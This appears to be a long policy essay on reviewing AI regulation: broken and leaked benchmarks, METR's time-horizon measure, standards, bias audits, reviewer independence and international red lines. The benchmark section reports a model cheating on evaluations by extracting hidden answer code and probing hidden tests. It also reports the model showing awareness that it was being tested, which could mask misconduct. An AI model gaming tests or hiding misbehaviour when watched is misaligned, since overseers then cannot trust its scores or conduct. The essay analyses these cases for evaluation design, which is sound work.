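A model can still pass a faulty problem if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Google's model sometimes needed only the problem's ID.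 The experiment established that answers had leaked into training data but did not measure how much the leaks had raised scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. By these counts, between 27% and 34% of the public tasks were broken.

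The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is too high for a test with so many broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task would have earned only 66% to 73% from those, so to reach 80.3% it must also have passed 28% to 42% of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete work, and on others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, but these cases can't be told apart from the score alone.

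New questions can reveal that a test's old ones have leaked. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on a hacking test but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt test may also be harder, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

### Running out of hard questions

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems in its mathematics test, FrontierMath, private. This makes leaks less likely, but it also kept outsiders from noticing mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, it released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

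Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, in July 2025 with research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, meaning the model had solved all but one problem. Researchers call a test saturated when top scores are this close to the maximum. The next model can improve on this score by at most one problem, however much more capable it is.

A saturated test can still be useful. If a law required chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, regulators would want every product to pass. But a saturated test can't measure how fast a capability is growing or show that systems still lack a dangerous one.

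One way to restore some difficulty is to use questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 open mathematical conjectures, each of which must be settled with a proof that a computer can check. Each of the five AI systems tested had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Because the conjectures were open, no solutions could have leaked into its training data, and there was no answer key that could contain errors. But nearly every model scores close to zero, so the test reveals little about differences between weaker systems.

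### When a model cheats or recognises a test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

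| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how testers counted cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring ordinary programming, but in a safety test it could hide a skill, because a model that breaks into the scoring system may also be able to break into other systems. Safety testers should publish the result both ways and report the cheating separately as part of the model's conduct.

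METR also saw the model reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, since a clean result could come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misconduct, though it doesn't establish that the model behaved better because it was being watched. METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell good conduct from concealment, which ordinary tests before release don't provide.

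### Who found the faults

Another weakness in METR's test is that METR estimates how long each task takes a person from the times of people who succeeded, and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst outside METR, identifies this weakness and recalculates the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included.

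| Test | Fault | Who found it | Connection to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests, leaked answers | OpenAI | Selected the problems, and its own models take the test |
| SWE-bench Pro | Faulty tests and descriptions | OpenAI | Had recommended it, and its own models take the test |
| FrontierMath | Faulty problems | Epoch AI | Owns the test, which OpenAI funded |
| METR's time horizon | Cheating | METR | Owns the test, but OpenAI had to approve the post |
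| METR's time horizon | Uncertain human times | ErnestScribbler | None |

OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for errors in SWE-bench Verified, because the errors lowered its models' scores. It had less reason to look for leaks, which raised the scores, so it deserves some credit for reporting both. A developer that found only a leak might well not report it.

SWE-bench's problems were public, so anyone could check them for errors, but any developer could also train on them. FrontierMath's were private, and many of its errors remained until the owner checked the problems. A test owner can partly avoid this trade-off by keeping the problems private and giving a reviewer confidential access.

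### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally reviews each of its standards within five years of publication. National standards bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. The main international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028. If the national bodies vote to revise it, the new text could take another two or three years.

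This pace is tolerable for a standard on how a company should organise its risk management. It would be far too slow for one that named Tier 4 of FrontierMath as the measure of a model's mathematical ability, since that test remained useful for 14 months. A standards body could put the approved tests in a separate list and let a small committee change it within weeks.

European standards bodies have struggled to finish the first versions of their AI standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and in October 2025 adopted emergency measures meant to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delay helped persuade legislators to postpone the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027. Even if the bodies meet their new target, companies will have about eleven months to apply the standards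 before the duties take effect.

A company that follows a standard gains the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If the standard later proves inadequate, a national government or the Parliament can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference, which removes the legal protection even before anyone has rewritten the standard. An objection can therefore trigger an early review, but only if a government or the Parliament notices the problem.

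The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more flexible review schedule. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the code's review "as appropriate", particularly as new standards appear, but sets no date. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, however, must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate.

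The code also avoids naming a benchmark that could go out of date. It requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, which includes checking that a result holds outside the test and that others could reproduce it. Under those terms, a developer could not easily defend a SWE-bench Verified score now, even though nobody has amended the code to exclude it. The weakness is that each developer first judges for itself whether its tests are good enough.

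### A calculation that misses the top candidates

The calculation in New York City's hiring rule has a different problem, which is that it can be done correctly and still miss discrimination. For their 2025 study *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the impact ratios from the share of each sex and race or ethnicity category that scored above the median. But employers rarely interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and an employer interviews the ten with the highest scores. If 50 men and 50 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if all ten people interviewed are men.

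Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants do not state their sex, and the tool selects 20 of them. If all 100 are women, the tool has selected 110 of 300 women, and the ratio falls to 0.73, below the regulators' traditional warning level of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratio below 0.8, but that missing data could often have hidden one.

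They also criticised audits that combined data in opaque ways or relied on "test data" instead of records of the employer's own applicants. The rule sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.3 could meet the audit requirement by publishing that ratio, although the employer might still lose a discrimination lawsuit.

Audits are hard to compare from year to year because some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy. They recommended standard formats and a central, permanent archive, which would let reviewers see whether a tool had become fairer or the employer had only changed the data.

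### A review protocol

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any AI model that can break into a realistic company network without human help, and a regulator needs a test for this ability.

The test's owner should first publish its purpose and the conditions under which a result counts. For the hacking test, these might include how much computing time the model gets, which tools it can use, how the scorer treats cheating, and how many faulty tasks are acceptable. The conditions should match the claim people want to make. METR (2026) estimated that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if broken tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, the measured horizon would be zero for every model.

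The test should also expire, perhaps 18 months after launch, or sooner if the best score passes 90% or an error check fails. Developers should still have to test their models after that, but a low score on the old version should no longer count as evidence that a model lacks the ability. Developers would then gain nothing by delaying a harder replacement. The regulator would need to have the replacement ready, since it would be unfair to penalise a company for not taking a test that doesn't exist.

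For the error check, the reviewer should draw tasks at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding tests that accept bad work. If 5% or more of the tasks in a large set are faulty, a random sample of 59 has at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one. Finding no faults in such a sample is therefore good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%. Ruling out a fault rate of 1% with the same confidence would require a much larger sample.

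Reviewers also need to watch how models attempt the tasks. Three engineers approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release and still missed at least 82 faulty ones. Many of the faults became obvious only when correct solutions failed. AI tools can speed up this work but shouldn't do it alone, since human engineers found 49 more broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro than the agent-assisted review did.

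An evaluation's owner should write several equivalent sets of tasks at the start, keep the spares private and switch to a new set when one leaks. Comparing scores on public and private tasks can reveal a leak, but only if there are enough tasks. For example, OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath's solutions, while Epoch AI held out the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reliably detecting a real ten-point gap would have required nearly 400 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath contains in total.

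An easier check is to include a few tasks that no model could pass without having seen the answer, such as one whose hidden tests require an arbitrary function name. The scorer would leave these tasks out of the results. If a model passed several of them, the owner would have reason to suspect a leak or an attack on the scoring system.

Finally, the owner needs a rule for comparing the old version with the new one. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% overall on the original Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version, but the gap exaggerates the difference between the models because about 38% of the original problems needed correction or removal. If GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were all on sound problems, it solved about 60% of those. The owner should run several older models on the new version and publish both sets of scores. Epoch AI has made a start by keeping a changelog and leaving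 *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* online.

### Current or comparable

A test that never changes eventually measures the wrong thing, but every change makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones. Several times in 2026, METR has had to choose between updating a test and keeping its results comparable.

In January, METR (2026) added tasks and changed the software that runs them. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By March, the strongest models completed so many of the tasks that results had become sensitive to the choice of statistical method. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

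METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A test limited to programming would have missed this weakness. But next year's staff may have different standards for a useful evaluation, whereas a computer can mark a program the same way every year.

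ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the doubling time is less sensitive to such changes than the horizons themselves. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. The analysis is a blog post, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the trend as well.

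Laws usually set thresholds on the level, which is the less certain of these numbers. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours might really be at 9 or 46, on either side of a 40-hour limit. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping one small private test set unchanged for as long as possible to follow the trend, and renewing a second test whenever necessary to decide which models need safeguards. A result close to the threshold should lead to more testing before anyone relies on it.

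Models will eventually score near the maximum on the unchanged test set too, so the regulator must introduce its replacement early enough to run both sets on the same models for a while. Developers often withdraw old models from sale, so the regulator should require them to keep a few available for testing so that scores on the two sets can be compared.

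## Who should conduct the reviews?

The work suits three reviewers. An audit office can review the regulator, a scientific panel can review the tests, and a standing reviewer who reports to the legislature can review the list of bans. Any of them can lose its independence. In the United States, officials under presidents of both parties have dismissed whole panels of scientific advisers. Australian governments left a security-law reviewer's recommendations unanswered, and one government tried to abolish his office.

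### Five parts of independence

The law that creates a reviewer should answer five questions:

- Who appoints the reviewer, and who can end the term early?
- Who sets the budget?
- Which documents, staff and AI systems may the reviewer see, and can anyone refuse?
- Who decides when the report comes out and what it leaves out?
- Does anyone have to accept or reject each finding publicly, with reasons, by a deadline?

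One weakness in how a review is set up can cancel out several strengths. Suppose the parliament that banned cloned-voice sales calls appoints a reviewer for seven years and no minister can dismiss her. If the ministry funds only one assistant and delays the release of each report by nine months, her job security achieves little.

| Reviewer | Appointment and dismissal | Money | Access | Publication | Duty to respond |
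|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its own safety policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Complete | Anthropic | None |
| UK parliamentary committee | The Houses of Parliament | Parliament | Can require documents and witnesses | The committee | Two months, by convention |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | President appoints; removal starts in Congress | Congress | Agency records | GAO | Agencies report to Congress within 180 days |
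| UK terrorism law reviewer | Home Secretary | Home Office | Secret documents | Home Secretary sends the report to Parliament | By convention |
| Australian security law monitor | Governor-General, on the government's advice; dismissal only for cause | Government | Can compel evidence | Minister, by a deadline | None in the original law |
| US air quality committee | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | EPA | Research and EPA's drafts | The committee | EPA must explain important differences |
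| AI Act's expert panel | European Commission | European Commission | Through the Commission | Its alerts go to the AI Office | The Commission may act |
| Private auditor in Illinois | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer, with redactions | None |

### Letting the author review the rule

Whoever writes a rule knows it best but may not want to publish its faults. The European Commission's late review of its own bans is one example. Another is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked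 a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody while rivals carried on. Chris Painter of the AI evaluator METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

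Anthropic's argument is serious, and the company published its reasons. But it had made the promise to restrain itself in a competitive industry, and then decided on its own that competition was a reason to drop the promise. An outside reviewer could have asked how close its models were to the old threshold at the time and what evidence it had about its rivals. The new policy provides for outside review of some of Anthropic's risk reports, though Anthropic picks the reviewers.

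### Legislators and auditors

A legislature can review its own laws. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews state agencies before they expire, has ten legislators and two members of the public. Because most of its members can vote on its recommendations in the legislature, it is more likely than an outside expert to get them into law. But the legislators may be reviewing something they voted for, and lobbyists already know them.

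Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has reviewed the country's AI law, draws its members from both Houses of Parliament and several parties. It can require documents and examine witnesses, and it held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, found the law "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The inquiry took 14 months, and members acknowledged that many relevant events had happened since they stopped taking evidence.

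The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. The government eventually published a response. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government did not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body and said it would keep the current framework under review. The two-month deadline is a convention, so the committee could do little when ministers missed it.

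Audit offices usually have stronger protection. Voters elect the New York State Comptroller, so New York City's mayor could not remove the official who had called a city department's enforcement ineffective. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can start the process of removing them. GAO is still vulnerable through its budget. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting it nearly in half, although Congress did not adopt the cut.

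Auditors generally examine how a law is carried out rather than whether the law is a good one. British legislation bars the head of the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy objectives. An office under that rule could report that a regulator had ignored 300 complaints about emotion recognition at work, but it could not recommend extending the workplace ban to shops.

### One person with access to secrets

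Britain and Australia each appoint a single senior lawyer to review their security laws. These posts are a useful example for AI because, as with security laws, some of the best evidence about bans is secret, such as how much a model can help someone make a weapon.

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has limited formal independence. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, the Home Office pays the reviewer, and the Home Secretary sends the report to Parliament. The post has still been influential. In 2014 Parliament passed an emergency law on communications data, due to expire at the end of 2016, and ordered the reviewer to examine the wider rules on surveillance. *A Question of Trust*, published in 2015 by David Anderson, who then held the post, recommended replacing the existing patchwork of laws with one comprehensive law and having judges authorise warrants. The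 Investigatory Powers Act 2016 adopted the first recommendation and part of the second. Ministers kept the power to issue warrants, but a judge had to approve them.

The expiry date helped because ministers needed a new law by the end of 2016, and Anderson's report was ready when they began to write it. His reputation and his access to secret material probably helped too, since ministers could not easily claim that he did not understand the threat.

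Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor has stronger powers. The monitor can compel witnesses and documents, the prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition about the appointment, and a minister must publish the unclassified report within a set number of parliamentary sitting days. The first monitor, Bret Walker, recommended in 2012 that Parliament abolish preventative detention orders, under which police can hold people without charge to stop an attack. The government did not respond, and Parliament kept the orders. In 2014 a new government introduced a bill to abolish the monitor's office but later dropped it.

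The comparison covers only two reviewers, and Anderson's recommendations also suited a government that wanted broad powers on a firmer legal footing. But it suggests that a reviewer's right to see documents achieves little if ministers can ignore what the reviewer finds in them. An AI law should require a response by a set date, and missing that date should have a consequence, such as a debate in parliament within two weeks.

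### Scientists whom an official can dismiss

The US Clean Air Act requires a committee of seven independent scientists to advise EPA on its air quality standards. If an EPA proposal differs in an important respect from the committee's advice, EPA has to explain why. In 2006 the committee unanimously recommended an ozone limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, but in 2008 EPA chose 75. The duty to explain did not change that decision, but it put the disagreement on the public record, where critics and later administrations could use it.

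EPA's head appoints the committee's members and can also dismiss them. In 2018 the agency disbanded the specialist panel that had advised the committee on fine particles. Most of the panel's former members then met without EPA's support and recommended a tighter limit. In March 2021 the new Biden administration's EPA dismissed the whole committee, saying it wanted to restore balance and scientific integrity. In January 2025 the new Trump administration's EPA dismissed the members who had replaced them.

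The AI Act's panel of independent experts has a similar weakness. Its members must be independent of AI companies, but the Commission selects them. They can warn the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk and ask the Commission to demand information from its developer. The Commission does not have to act on a warning. This arrangement works well enough for monitoring companies, but it would work badly for reviewing the AI Office, because the panel exists to support that office. The panel also has no formal role in the yearly assessment of Article 5.

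### Auditors and their customers

The Illinois audit law stops a developer from tying its auditor's fee to the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

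Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the main result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A state could copy this for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder, though, because few firms can test a frontier model, and many of those already work for a developer.

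Two California bills proposed state oversight of private AI reviewers, but neither had become law by the end of 2025. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A register would help a regulator remove a dishonest auditor, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Certification carries a greater risk because, if approved organisations compete for customers, a developer can choose the most lenient one, and someone harmed by the model may then find it harder to win damages.

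### A board that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes, including the surveillance power in Section 702. It has five seats with staggered six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party. In 2023 a majority recommended requiring court approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three members whom Democrats had chosen. One seat was already vacant, so the board was left with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued. The board's statute does not say when a president may dismiss a member, but in May 2025 a federal judge held that Congress had implicitly limited that power and ruled the dismissals unlawful. The government appealed, and the appeals court put the ruling on hold.

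A board without a quorum cannot adopt a report. Even a complete victory in court would not have restored the months the members lost. The sudden collapse also affected people outside the United States, because the European Commission had relied partly on the board's oversight when it approved transfers of Europeans' personal data to American companies.

Legislators could prevent some of this by stating the grounds for dismissal in law, keeping members in office until their successors arrive, and allowing the remaining members and staff to publish any review already under way. In the United States, the courts may not let Congress limit a president's power to dismiss executive branch officials, so a reviewer in the legislative branch, such as GAO, would be safer.

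### The case for political control

A government that dismisses its advisers can sometimes defend the decision. Voters may have elected it to reduce regulation, and a rival government may have chosen the unelected advisers for their views. If governments can't remove advisers, one government can use long appointments to bind the next. Ministers also have to answer for a ban that proves too weak or too strict, while reviewers may never have to face the people who lose their jobs because of a ban they recommended.

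In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made part of this argument, concluding that decisions about the risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee also wanted independent checks on developers' safety claims, so it was not asking for ministers to control the evidence.

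The distinction between factual findings and political choices is sound. If a reviewer finds that a detection tool misses 30% of cloned voices, that figure does not depend on who wins an election. Whether a country should tolerate the resulting fraud for the sake of cheaper telephone services is a political choice. But the two are not always easy to separate. Engineers would study different harms than human rights lawyers would, so whoever chooses the panel influences its findings before anyone collects evidence.

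Elected politicians should therefore help appoint reviewers but have limited power to dismiss them. An outside body such as a national academy could draw up a shortlist, a minister could choose from it, and a parliamentary committee could confirm the choice. A single seven-year term would outlast most governments and prevent the hope of reappointment from influencing the reviewer. However, a lazy or biased reviewer would also be hard to remove, and some of the political pressure would shift to the people who write the shortlist.

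### International reviewers without inspectors

The proposals for international red lines are ambitious, but none of the bodies behind them can inspect an AI company.

| Body | What it can do | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Campaign and bring diplomats and experts together | It is a civil society initiative |
| UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | Investigate, report and write to companies | Companies can ignore the letters |
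| UN Human Rights Council | Pass resolutions and appoint investigators | Its resolutions do not bind governments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess research and publish reports | It cannot demand access to a model |

The campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025 and now lists more than 300 prominent signatories. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It does not endorse a particular list, although experts at its workshops repeatedly raised six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and child safety.

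The campaigners want any future treaty to list prohibitions, include ways to verify compliance and have member countries set up an independent body to oversee it. They also suggest an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear sites because governments have agreed to let them in. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as another precedent, since its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

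Compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can weigh a chemical and watch someone destroy it, but no comparable check can establish that a model will never help a user make one. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, puts the burden of proof on developers. It also acknowledges that developers probably cannot prove that many current systems built on large language models will stay within a red line. Applied strictly, that standard would keep many current models off the market, and governments are unlikely to give an international body the power to enforce it. An inspectorate could start by checking simpler things, such as whether a developer had run the tests it reported.

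The treaty body would face the same problem as national reviewers. If the member countries appoint its leaders and fund it, those with the largest AI companies will probably have the most influence over it.

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines and for independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He said he would write to AI companies urging them to reduce risks within their control. On 6 October the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, by the legal scholar Yuval Shany, describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to the effects of AI on human rights. The resolution calls on governments to consider those effects when they write their own rules,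 and supports impact assessments, human oversight and access to remedies. Shany welcomes it but thinks it "falls short in several ways".

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more than the International Atomic Energy Agency, because it assesses existing research but does not prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel could help national reviewers by publishing an agreed summary of the evidence on each proposed red line, which a small country could use instead of paying for its own research.

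### The end-2026 deadline

By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines and were almost certain to miss the goal in its original form. The campaign's plan for the end of the year was already more modest than its headline demand. It called for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to start negotiating a treaty.

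The closest thing to the joint statement came on 22 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called that day for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This call still falls short of a treaty negotiation.

In November, governments and companies backed independent assessments of AI models in a text organised by France. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as reported in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).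 That would put the deadline in late 2027. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which covers the same summit, quotes him asking countries only to begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue either version.

The General Assembly is due to vote in December on a resolution about AI, though campaigners had a different one in mind. Russia drafted the resolution, which supports the scientific panel and the UN's yearly dialogue on AI governance, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). A committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, India and China voted for it, while the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась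 принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western governments particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology. The split is awkward for the scientific panel, which needs governments on both sides to trust it.

The United States is the largest obstacle to international inspection. At the Security Council in September, its representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. Most of the companies an international inspector would want to visit are American, so a treaty on frontier models without the United States would cover few of the developers. Supporters of such a treaty point out that middle powers agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers, but that ban changed what its members did with their own weapons.

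10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of its four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The United States belongs to the G20, so an agreement there would be harder to reach than one among willing governments but would cover more of the industry.

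### One body or several

The two British committees disagree about how to divide the work within the UK. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body for AI. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body would test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order products off the market, write binding codes, punish companies and order remedies for individuals. Parliament would ban some uses after a public consultation. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the proposed bans cover inferring people's emotions and developing very powerful systems that could evade human control.

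The business committee wants ministers to set the limits, the AI Security Institute (a government research body) to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

There is a good case for one body. At least 13 British regulators deal with some part of AI, and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Someone wrongly rejected for a flat by an algorithm should not have to work out which regulator to call. A single body could also use its scarce engineers where they are most needed. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that it could lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and might impose one approach on all of them.

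Most of these arguments concern who should regulate AI and do not settle who should review the regulator. The more powers a country gives a single body, the more it needs an outside reviewer, because a body that writes the codes, runs the tests and brings the cases would otherwise be reviewing its own work in all three areas.

The case for using a single outside reviewer instead is strongest in small countries. Three reviewers need three budgets, and they may each ask the same company for the same records. They may also miss a problem that none of them is assigned to review. But a single reviewer would need expertise in auditing, test design and constitutional law, and a government could suppress every review at once by taking control of that office or cutting its funding.

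A larger country should divide the work among three reviewers. A standing reviewer with secure tenure and access to confidential evidence should examine the red list, because the job calls for legal judgement and public consultation as well as data. The legislature would then decide on any changes. The national audit office should examine enforcement, since it already knows how to review case files, follow complaints and re-inspect a sample of companies. In the EU, the European Court of Auditors could examine the AI Office while officials from other member states assessed each national authority, much as governments already assess each other's controls on money laundering. A scientific panel should review evaluation standards. It should be able to see unpublished test questions, and its members should have no financial ties to developers. National academies, rather than the regulator, should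 nominate them.

These reviewers should share their evidence before they write their recommendations. Suppose fraud by cloned voice keeps rising after a ban on cloned-voice sales calls. The panel finds that the regulator's detection test misses a third of cloned voices. The audit office finds that the regulator opened only four cases from 900 complaints. The standing reviewer finds that half of the fraud now arrives as recorded messages, which the ban does not cover. If parliament had only the standing reviewer's report, it might extend the ban to messages without fixing the test or the weak enforcement. The standing reviewer should therefore publish all three sets of findings together each year, and the other two reviewers should be free to publish their own reports in full.
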